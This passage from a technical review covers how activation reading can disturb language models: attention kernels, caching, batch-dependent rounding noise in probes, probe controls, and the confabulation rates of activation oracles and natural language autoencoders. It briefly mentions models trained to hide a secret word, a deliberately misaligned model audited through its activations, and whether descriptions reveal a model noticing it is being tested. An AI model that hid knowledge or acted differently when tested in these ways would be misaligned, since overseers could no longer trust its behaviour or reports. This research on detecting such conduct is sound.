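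Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report a much larger effect in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*. They were comparing ways to shrink a model's stored record of earlier tokens, and one method needed the attention weights. Switching Qwen2.5-7B to eager attention, with no compression, cut its score on a long-text benchmark from 0.897 to 0.611. That drop was larger than the method's whole deficit, so they withdrew their ranking of it. Rounding rarely lowers a score this much, so the two attention routines may have differed in some other way too. Anyone who read attention weights from the eager version would have been studying a much worse model than the original.

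Researchers can read attention weights without switching away from the fused routine. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a study of models that control robots, leaves that routine running, copies only the inputs to each attention layer, and uses those copies to recompute the one table of attention weights it needs. The recomputed weights may differ slightly from the originals because of rounding, but the robot's model runs undisturbed.

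Shortcuts that save computing time can have the same effect as a new routine. When two prompts begin the same way, software can store the results for the shared part and reuse them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses this shortcut in an interpretability experiment and checks the results against the ordinary computation, because reuse can change the rounding. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, turning on this kind of reuse changed the output text for 30–52% of prompts across three models. In a follow-up on five sets of 200 problems, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, although 1–2% of the answers went from right to wrong.

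Software built to serve many users can save time by recording a sequence of chip operations once and then replaying it, but replay skips the Python code where researchers normally insert a copying step, or hook. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a tool for running probes on such servers, therefore turns replay off. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead include the copying step in the recording, and they say this leaves the model's output intact. That is plausible given the earlier finding that an inserted copying step usually left the output identical to the last bit.

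Some researchers collect activations by running the finished text through a second program instead of the serving software. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used this method and found small but significant differences between the two programs' token probabilities. Its activations therefore come from a slightly different computation from the one that generated the code.

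The worst errors come from copying the wrong thing. In the Llama models that *Undercurrent* supports, each layer returns two sets of numbers, and the first is only the latest contribution to the residual stream. Mistaking it for the whole stream produces an error about as large as the activation itself. Dumas reports that an update to a popular library changed how Qwen and Llama layers return their activations and silently broke many experiments. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes a counter that can freeze during replay while the totals keep growing, which inflates every average. In all these cases the measurement is distorted but the model is undisturbed, so its output doesn't reveal the error.

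The probes in that last study also cut the server's throughput by 52.8% when they ran at every step. A slower server may group requests into different batches, so copying activations could indirectly change the rounding even if the copies are exact.

### How much rounding noise affects probes

A probe is usually trained on activations from one setup and then used in another. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect of this mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and all three number formats. Khatri copied the residual stream at four depths, both at the end of the prompt and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a text message was spam. Khatri trained each probe on one format at batch size 4, then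 tested it on activations from the other setups.

In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length in Llama and Qwen, and by 0.5% in Gemma. In Gemma this was slightly more than the effect of converting the whole model from float32 to bfloat16. The noise hardly grew from layer to layer.

When both runs processed the same prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered 0.14% of classifications at the end of the prompt, but 2.1% of the first tokens the model generated. The generated token changes more often because a model choosing among 100,000 or more tokens often has two that are nearly tied, whereas the score of a probe with two possible answers is usually not that close to its threshold.

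One different token then leads to others, because the model reads its own output. By the 20th token, 25% of the bfloat16 runs had reached a different token from their counterparts at another batch size. Khatri compared the probes' verdicts at that point, this time across all the changes of format and batch size. They disagreed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in 0.15% where the tokens matched. About a fifth of the cases had diverged, so the overall rate was

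$$0.206 \times 12.87\% + 0.794 \times 0.15\% \approx 2.8\%$$

Most of this 2.8% comes from differences in the text of the two runs, not from reading errors, and the probe's readings may be accurate for both. But if capturing activations changes the batch size, a researcher can get an accurate reading of a response that the model would not otherwise have written.

Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. Someone who cares about individual cases, such as which messages a safety monitor blocks, would need to compare the verdicts one by one.

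Khatri's tasks were fairly easy, and the batches were small for a commercial server. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to the noise, since they have to handle harder cases with few false alarms. Methods that depend on which activations are closest together are also more sensitive. In bfloat16, the noise changed some activations' lists of ten nearest neighbours even when the prompt stayed the same.

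### How the noise depends on format and shape

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the noise in the model's output instead of its activations. They ran each text through a small Qwen2.5 model alone, then alone again, then in a batch of 32. The two runs alone never disagreed on the top token. The batch did change the gap between the two highest logits, which determines how easily noise can change the model's choice. They repeated the test in each format, with 32,640 predictions each time:

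| Format | Mantissa bits | Smallest change in the gap | Typical change in the gap | Predictions with a new top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.00000095 | 0.000012 | 0 |

For a logit between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are $8/128 = 0.0625$ apart, which is the smallest change the format can represent. Each extra mantissa bit halves this spacing. Float16 has 3 more mantissa bits than bfloat16, so its spacing is $2^3 = 8$ times smaller. Float32 has 13 more than float16, which makes the spacing another $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ times smaller.

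The noise scales only partly with precision, although Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the scaling as exact. From bfloat16 to float16, the typical change shrinks about eightfold, in line with the gain in precision. From float16 to float32, it shrinks by a factor of about 870, much less than the gain in precision. Float32 is fine enough to show the small errors that build up over many additions, whereas the coarser formats often round them away. In bfloat16 and float16, the gap did not change for about half of the predictions.

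For some input sizes the noise disappeared. In bfloat16, with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap in about 54% of predictions, but a batch of 32 changed none. With texts of 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed it. In these cases the software presumably added the numbers in the same order for the single text and for the batch. A researcher who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that batching never affects this model. The operation that produced noise on Nvidia's chips gave identical bits on Apple's, whatever the batch size.

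Researchers shouldn't assume that rounding errors are independent and random. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, compared single and batched multiplications of random matrices 10,000 times. If the errors in bfloat16 had been independent and random, the position of the largest output would have changed in 1.36% of trials, but it never changed. Random matrices are a poor substitute for a trained model, where such changes do occur, but the result shows the risk of estimating the noise from a formula instead of measuring it.

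### When the reading is a small difference

A 1% error matters little for a probe with a wide margin, but it can ruin the measurement of an effect that is only 1% of the activation. This problem arises when researchers subtract nearly equal activations.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied merged models. To make one, a researcher trains two copies of a model on different tasks, A and B, and adds both sets of weight changes to the original. Zhu wanted to know how much each layer made the two tasks interfere. The method gives the same input to four versions of the layer, one with no changes, one with A's, one with B's and one with both, and combines their outputs:

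$$G = F_{AB} - F_A - F_B + F_0$$

If the two sets of changes add up, $G$ is zero. Suppose the four outputs should be 103.4, 101.1, 102.2 and 100.0, which makes $G$ equal to 0.1. The nearest bfloat16 numbers are 103.5, 101, 102 and 100, which make $G$ equal to 0.5. Rounding changes each output by at most about 0.2%, but it makes $G$ five times its correct value.

Zhu found a similar effect in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. When Zhu recomputed the layers in float32, the estimates shrank to 14–23% of their bfloat16 values and pointed in largely different directions. Zhu concluded that 75–90% of the original estimate was round-off error.

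Rounding error made the interference in Zhu's bfloat16 results look like a constant of the network. Summed over the layers, the interference was between 0.0101 and 0.0116 in all twelve combinations of tasks and prompts, because rounding error doesn't depend on the task. In float32, the values ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0040. Comparisons between conditions were more reliable, since both conditions contained similar rounding error and most of it cancelled.

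Rounding therefore sets the smallest difference that researchers can trust in a given number format, which also limits how small an intervention they can usefully make. To find this smallest difference, Zhu shifted the stored activations by half the spacing between neighbouring numbers in the format, calculated how far this moved the final result, and disregarded any layer whose measured effect was smaller than that.

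### What it takes to remove the noise

The noise depends on the number format, the routine, the batch and the chip, all of which are engineering choices, and with some combinations it is exactly zero. It therefore doesn't set a minimum disturbance that reading has to cause. Researchers can usually eliminate it if they accept higher memory use or slower computation.

The simplest remedy is float32. When Khatri changed only the batch size in float32, none of 201,960 probe verdicts changed, and neither did any of the generated tokens that Khatri checked. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, float32 takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Khatri had to move the two 8-billion-parameter models to a larger chip to run them in float32. Float32 also doesn't guarantee identical bits, since Gemma's activations still varied with the batch size by about 5 parts in 10 million.

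If a company runs its model in bfloat16, a researcher who reads a float32 version is studying a slightly different computation, and more hardware can't fix that. In Gemma, the activations differed by about 0.4%. This difference hardly matters for studying what the weights have learned, but it matters more for explaining why the deployed model gave a particular answer, because the float32 version may have chosen the other token in a near-tie.

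The other remedy is to use batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on Qwen3-8B, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention routine cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% slower than the standard software. Matrix multiplication on its own lost only about 20% of its speed.

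Batch-invariant routines keep bfloat16's coarse spacing, so they wouldn't have fixed Zhu's estimate. They also have to be in use both during the reading and during the run it is supposed to describe, because switching to them changes the order of addition too.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried a third approach, training models to leave a wider gap between their two highest logits. The top token then changed 35% less often, but accuracy on maths problems fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. This approach suits interpretability poorly, because the training alters the model that the researcher wanted to study. A simpler option is to run the model with and without the copying step, keeping the routine, batch and format the same, and compare the two outputs bit by bit.

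## Probes that mislead without touching the model

If a researcher's copying step passes that bit-by-bit comparison, the researcher has an exact record of an undisturbed model. The record is a list of numbers, so getting from it to "this sentence is about a spider" requires a reader, usually a second model trained to produce such descriptions, and the reader can be wrong. "Floor" here means the smallest error that a reader must add even when the disturbance is zero. Khatri's experiments showed that rounding contributes little to this error.

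### What the probe learned by itself

A linear probe multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and converts the resulting scores into a probability for each label:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labelled examples, while the weights of the model under study stay fixed. Researchers then test the probe on new examples, because a good fit to the training examples may mean nothing. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 1,000 examples can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

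Testing on new examples doesn't solve the whole problem, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. New sentences mostly contain familiar words, so a probe could do well by recognising each word and recalling its usual tag. To measure this, they gave every distinct word a random tag. If "web" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. Knowing English doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise the tags. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

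$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer therefore improved accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point, while memorising raised accuracy on the random tags by more than 20 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4), so the two measures rank the layers differently.

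Later researchers kept the idea of a control but argued about its design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible model for the control only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score belongs to the probe alone. Its method, which gets the tags by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags even though other tests had suggested that this probe contributed the least of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so memorising thousands of random tags takes many bits, and researchers can see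 the difference between real and random tags without tuning the probe's size.

These checks don't catch a probe that detects the wrong thing. The probe that reports a spider whenever it finds the word "web" hasn't memorised random labels, so its selectivity could be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

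A better control isolates the suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a successful patch. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the activations and success. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The probes therefore detected something besides position, although that could be another correlate.

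### Readable but unused

Even a correct reading may describe something that the model doesn't use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* gives a minimal example, in which a probe could perfectly read information from one part of an activation while the rest of the network uses only the other part. The "Spanish" pattern was a milder example, since Claude continued a Spanish text without relying on that pattern.

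In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed testing for use by removing the information, which they called amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for a property and take the direction $w$ that it relies on, scaled to length 1. They then delete that direction from the activation:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If a linear probe reads a property along the direction $w = (1, 0)$, deleting that direction turns an activation of $(3, 5)$ into $(0, 5)$. Researchers then train another probe on what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model finishes its run on the altered activations. If its predictions get worse than they do after deleting the same number of random directions, the model was using the property. In the language model BERT, how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions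 depended on it.

However, removing information is an intervention and can cause distortion that reading avoids. Suppose an activation $h$ is always 1 for nouns and −1 for everything else, and the next layer has two units that compute $\max(0, 0.5 + h)$ and $\max(0, 0.5 - h)$. A noun gives 1.5 and 0, and any other word gives 0 and 1.5. Deleting the information sets $h$ to 0, and both units output 0.5. The two units are never active together on ordinary text, so a bad prediction afterwards may come from both being active and not from the missing information. Removal can also make information seem unused when the model does use it, because removing everything that a linear probe can find may leave the information in a nonlinear form that later layers can still use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing a few directions can mislead even when the output changes as intended,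 as in the three-unit example from Grant and colleagues.

### Features of the activations or of the model

A 2025 post from Apollo Research, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, extends the worry from single probes to methods that break activations into parts, such as sparse autoencoders. It argues that studying a layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features that explain the statistics of those activations, which may not be the features the model computes with.

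One example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use as few active features as possible for each input. Having one feature for each of the four kinds of object requires only one active feature per input, whereas having separate features for colour and shape requires two. The autoencoder therefore learns a "blue square" feature, even though nothing later in the model uses that combination as a unit.

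In another example, ten neurons together compute $x^2$. The next step uses only one weighted sum of their values, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters. The other nine are by-products. Someone looking only at the ten values has no reason to pick the right direction, because the next step's weights determine it. Real layers may run thousands of such calculations on overlapping neurons, and the by-products could look meaningful because each is active on inputs related to some task.

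In the LessWrong discussion of *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader pointed out that a researcher could notice from the activations alone that the four objects divide by colour and shape. The author replied that this division might be present without the model using it, but agreed that the post contained no conclusive argument. Another commenter defended activations, arguing that no one can tell from the weights what a classifier distinguishes, or whether it is safe, without knowing the inputs it works on.

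The post's remedies include using activations or gradients from several layers and studying the weights directly. Its argument is therefore weaker against methods that already use information about what happens later in the model, such as the Jacobian lens used on Claude, which chooses its directions by their effect on the output.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network makes a useful control, because any feature found there comes from the input, the architecture or the method. A probe can succeed on such a network for a simple reason. Suppose an untrained layer multiplies the input $x$ by a random square matrix $R$. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so for any linear probe $w$ that works on the input,

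$$w^\top x = (w^\top R^{-1})(Rx)$$

The probe $w^\top R^{-1}$ works exactly as well on the random layer. Its success shows that the layer preserved the information, but it isn't evidence of learning. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* therefore counts a representation as learned only if an equally simple probe can't read it directly from the input. By this standard, finding a map of the world in a language model doesn't show that the model learned it, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map.

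Explanations of a network's features can also score well when the network is random. Researchers often grade a sparse autoencoder by having a language model describe what each feature responds to, then measuring how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that in many settings, autoencoders fitted to randomly initialised transformers got grades similar to those fitted to trained ones. A good grade therefore can't show that a feature reflects learning, since a feature that responds to a particular word is easy to describe in either network.

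The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites a 2018 test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered. Randomising the model left many aspects of the maps unchanged. In the 2025 paper's own experiments, probes built on autoencoder features seemed helpful in many settings until they were compared with stronger baselines.

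### Readers that answer in English

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models, called oracles, on about a million examples. The researcher types a question containing placeholder tokens, and the software adds activations copied from the model under study to the oracle's residual stream at those positions. This intervenes on the oracle but not on the model under study.

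Some of what oracles output can't have come from the input text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle hadn't been trained on activations from a model with a secret.

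Other tests can be passed without access to the model's activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has, to a model that received the original text but no activations. With Llama, the text-only model and the trained activation reader both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68% and the activation reader 61%. Li and colleagues also tested readers that had knowledge the target model lacked. These readers often answered from their own knowledge, so their answers could mislead someone trying to find out what the target model had learned.

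A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both improve by reducing the error

$$\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the description and $\hat h(z)$ the rebuilt activation. Nothing in this formula requires $z$ to be true. The descriptions nonetheless helped auditing agents discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. They also contained false claims about the text at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a substantial rate. Given a passage on Korean history, for instance, a description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned.

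Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem by having a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the source text. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support for the autoencoders that Anthropic released, versions that Lek and colleagues trained by the same method, and versions trained by their alternative, Flow-NLA.

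| Model under study | Released | Retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

These rates don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, the descriptions of its activations mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", and editing the plan to "mouse" often changed the rhyme. A check against the text written so far could mark the claim about a plan as unsupported. But many errors are plain inventions. For example, one source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

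The descriptions were still useful. Given only the released autoencoders' descriptions, another language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Training can reward a false name that resembles the right one, because it may help the autoencoder's second model rebuild the activation. Training can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The description "horizontal" rules out half of these, but the remaining two average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than before. Flow-NLA rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possible activations, even when the average stays the same. Its descriptions kept most of the usefulness and made fewer unsupported claims.

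Findings conflict on whether ordinary training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in Claude's autoencoders, whereas Lek and colleagues found that both unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. They used different models and different judges, so both could be right. In either case, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual claims are true. Lek and colleagues also cite work by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, in which autoencoders with different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well but gave explanations that differed in plausibility.

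### Checking what a reader adds

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests a claim in a description by reversing it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. If it gets no worse, the claim wasn't carrying information. A large drop doesn't prove the claim is true, because the two models may have developed a private code in which a false phrase stands for something real. Replacing the second model with an independent one can expose such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

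Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens, and that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence when the oracle wrote freely. Asking the oracle for a confidence number gave no useful signal.

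Repeating a measurement can't correct an error that every reading shares, and different measurement methods may give different results. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an oracle's answers with an autoencoder's descriptions of the same activations and found that they shared only a minority of their concepts.

Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check because nobody can look up the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and found that the descriptions less often, or at least no more often, mentioned being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation would have changed in the same way if it only encoded how artificial a prompt looked. The spider and web example has the same ambiguity.

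### A richer reader finds more and adds more

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared language models of different sizes as readers of activations from Llama-3.1-8B. With one earlier method, a reader with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.37 on questions about the original text, one with 4 billion scored 0.44, and Llama itself scored 0.49. The larger readers recovered more, but a larger model can also fill more gaps from what it learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their own method could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, whereas a linear probe presumably has less room to do so.

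A probe can sometimes extract about as much information with less error. When Hewitt and Liang cut their probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Flow-NLA made a similar improvement for descriptions in English. If extracting a given amount of information requires some minimum error, the earlier methods were well above it.

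However, suppressing the additions can make the descriptions less informative. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so the researchers limited it to a short final phase. That made the claims more accurate without much harm elsewhere, although the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts they had added to the activations.

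It can be hard to tell whether information in a description of a model's activations came from the activations or from the model that wrote the description. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's native language or the period of a book better from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The activations may have contained information that Qwen couldn't report. The describing model, which started as a copy of Qwen, may also have inferred some of that information while writing.

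There is no known general lower limit on a reader's error. A program that copies out the seventh number in an activation adds nothing of its own, and researchers can measure what a probe adds by training it on random labels or on a randomly initialized network. Readers that produce free text still have error rates far from zero, and researchers can measure those rates only for claims that someone can check. This is a serious practical limit, but better controls and training have already reduced the error.

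Better probes can't settle every question, however. Suppose an activation is always $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. One network outputs the first number and another outputs the second. Their activations and outputs are identical on every natural input, so reading both perfectly wouldn't reveal which number each network uses. In a network this small, the next layer's weights show the answer. The weights of a large network are much harder to interpret, so a researcher would probably change the first number and watch the output. Changing $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$ gives the network a combination it has never produced.

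## How small a change can be: noise, curvature and plateaus

The researcher with the two-number network can intervene much more gently than by moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, for example by lowering the first number to 0.99. If the output also falls by 0.01, the network uses the first number, and dividing the change in the output by the change in that number gives the exact strength of the connection, which is 1. If this always worked, researchers could make their interventions as small as they liked and hardly disturb the model.

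The floor is the smallest change that still gives a reliable answer, and rounding creates one even in this tiny network. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so when the researcher lowers the number from 1 to 0.99, the computer stores 0.9883. The output falls by 0.0117, and dividing by the intended 0.01 gives 1.17 instead of the correct 1. If the researcher lowers the number by only 0.001, it rounds back to 1, the output doesn't move, and the connection seems not to exist. Rounding matters less for larger changes, but in most networks larger changes introduce a different error because the output doesn't change in proportion to the input.

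### The best size for measuring a slope

Let $f(h)$ be some output, such as the gap between two logits, as a function of an activation $h$. A researcher wants to know how steeply $f$ changes as $h$ starts to move in a direction $u$. This slope is the local effect. The obvious method is to add $u$ at a small strength $\varepsilon$ and divide the change in output by $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{f(h + \varepsilon u) - f(h)}{\varepsilon}$$

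Taylor's theorem splits the change in output into a straight part and a curved part:

$$f(h + \varepsilon u) - f(h) = \varepsilon \times \text{slope} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \times \text{curvature}$$

The curvature is the second derivative of $f$ along $u$ at some point on the path. Dividing the difference in output by $\varepsilon$ gives the slope plus an error of $\varepsilon/2$ times the curvature, so a smaller change gives a smaller error. But if rounding shifts the measured difference by up to $\tau$, it adds an error of up to $\tau/\varepsilon$, which grows as the change shrinks.

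*Mechanistic Tomography*, by Vijay Erramilli, combines these errors in one bound:

$$|\text{error}| \leq \frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\kappa^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu$$

Here $L$ is an upper limit on how sharply the output curves in any direction within reach of the intervention. $\kappa$ is the distance the activation moves when $\varepsilon = 1$, or the root-mean-square distance if the measurement is averaged over many prompts. $\tau$ is the largest error that remains after the researcher subtracts the ordinary run's output from the altered run's. The last term, $\nu$, is the remaining sampling error from using a limited number of prompts, which the derivation treats as independent of $\varepsilon$.

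To find the best size, differentiate the first two terms with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set the result to zero:

$$\frac{L\kappa^2}{2} - \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{L\kappa^2}}$$

At this size the two terms are equal, and they add up to

$$\sqrt{2L\kappa^2\tau}$$

With $L\kappa^2 = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, for example, the best size is 0.2:

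| Size of change $\varepsilon$ | Curvature term | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.505 |

A change ten times too small is as bad as one ten times too large, so researchers who shrink an intervention to be safe can make the result much worse.

This method can't guarantee an error below 0.1, although the actual error may be smaller. The 0.1 depends on the noise, so it isn't a constant of the network. Dividing $\tau$ by 100 divides both the best size and the least error by 10. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, switching from bfloat16 to float32 cut the typical noise about 7,000-fold. If $\tau$ fell by as much, the best size and the least error would both shrink about 84-fold. With no noise, a smaller change would always be better, so there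 would be no best size.

The bound also depends on how many components the researcher changes at once. Pushing ten components by the same amount, in orthogonal directions, makes $\kappa^2$ ten times as large as pushing one. This reduces the best $\varepsilon$ to about a third and roughly triples the minimum error.

None of this is peculiar to neural networks. The square-root rule comes from numerical differentiation, where the task is to estimate a derivative from noisy values of a function. A standard trick from that field is to push the activation both ways and compare the two results:

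$$\frac{f(h + \varepsilon u) - f(h - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Subtracting the output at $h - \varepsilon$ from the output at $h + \varepsilon$ cancels the effect of the curvature at $h$, because $\varepsilon^2$ and $(-\varepsilon)^2$ are equal. For a smooth function, the remaining error in the estimated slope shrinks with $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so the researcher can use a larger change that stands out better from the noise.

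Erramilli offers the formula as a guide to designing experiments and does not estimate $L$ or $\tau$ for any model. Under the stated assumptions, a best size for the change exists, but nobody can yet use the formula to calculate the smallest trustworthy change for a particular language model. $L$ is especially hard to estimate because it has to account for the sharpest curvature anywhere the change could reach.

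### What a gradient leaves out

Researchers who have a model's weights can get the slope without making a change. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust a network during training, works backwards from the output and applies the chain rule at every step. To find the slope of $h^2$ at $h = 3$, it computes $2 \times 3 = 6$, whereas changing $h$ by 0.1 gives $(9.61 - 9)/0.1 = 6.1$. Backpropagation never subtracts two nearly equal outputs or divides by a small number, so the $\tau/\varepsilon$ term disappears. Ordinary rounding errors remain, but they aren't magnified in this way.

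Attribution patching uses these slopes to approximate activation patching. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activation in the ordinary run and the one that would have replaced it:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \nabla f(h) \cdot (h_{\text{other}} - h)$$

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which can mean thousands of runs, whereas one backward pass gives the slopes for every component.

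A slope describes the effect of a very small change in an activation, but a patch makes a large one. Suppose the output is $\tanh(h)$, which rises steeply at first and then levels off toward 1. At $h = 0$ the slope is 1, so attribution patching predicts that changing $h$ to 3 will raise the output by 3. The output actually rises by 0.995, so the prediction is about three times the actual effect even though the gradient is correct.

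Gradients can miss an effect that depends on two components changing together. If the output is the product of two activations that are both 0, the gradient with respect to each is 0. Changing either one alone does nothing, but setting both to 2 raises the output to 4. *Mechanistic Tomography* points out that more gradients at the same point can't reveal such an effect, so the researcher has to change both components together or measure the curvature.

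Curvature is an error if the researcher wants to estimate the slope, but it is part of the answer if the researcher wants to know what happens when "ant" replaces "spider". In the second case, the researcher can't choose the size of the change, because swapping a tenth of the concept is a different experiment.

### Correcting gradients with a few large changes

A compromise is to compute the gradient first and then check its predictions against a few full-sized changes. Erramilli tried this on a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden random processes. There were 32 places to intervene, one for each combination of layer and token position. Each test pushed several places at once and compared the combined response with the one predicted from the gradients. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average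 response.

At $\varepsilon = 5$, the uncorrected gradients scored 0.943. At $\varepsilon = 8$ they scored 0.818, because the response had started to level off and the gradients overestimated it. (These sizes aren't comparable with the 0.2 in the table above, which comes from a made-up example with different units.) Erramilli then multiplied all the predictions by a single number, fitted to a set of full-sized changes. On changes not used in the fitting, this raised the score at $\varepsilon = 8$ from 0.818 to 0.960. A map of the effects built directly from full-sized changes, without gradients, scored 0.969.

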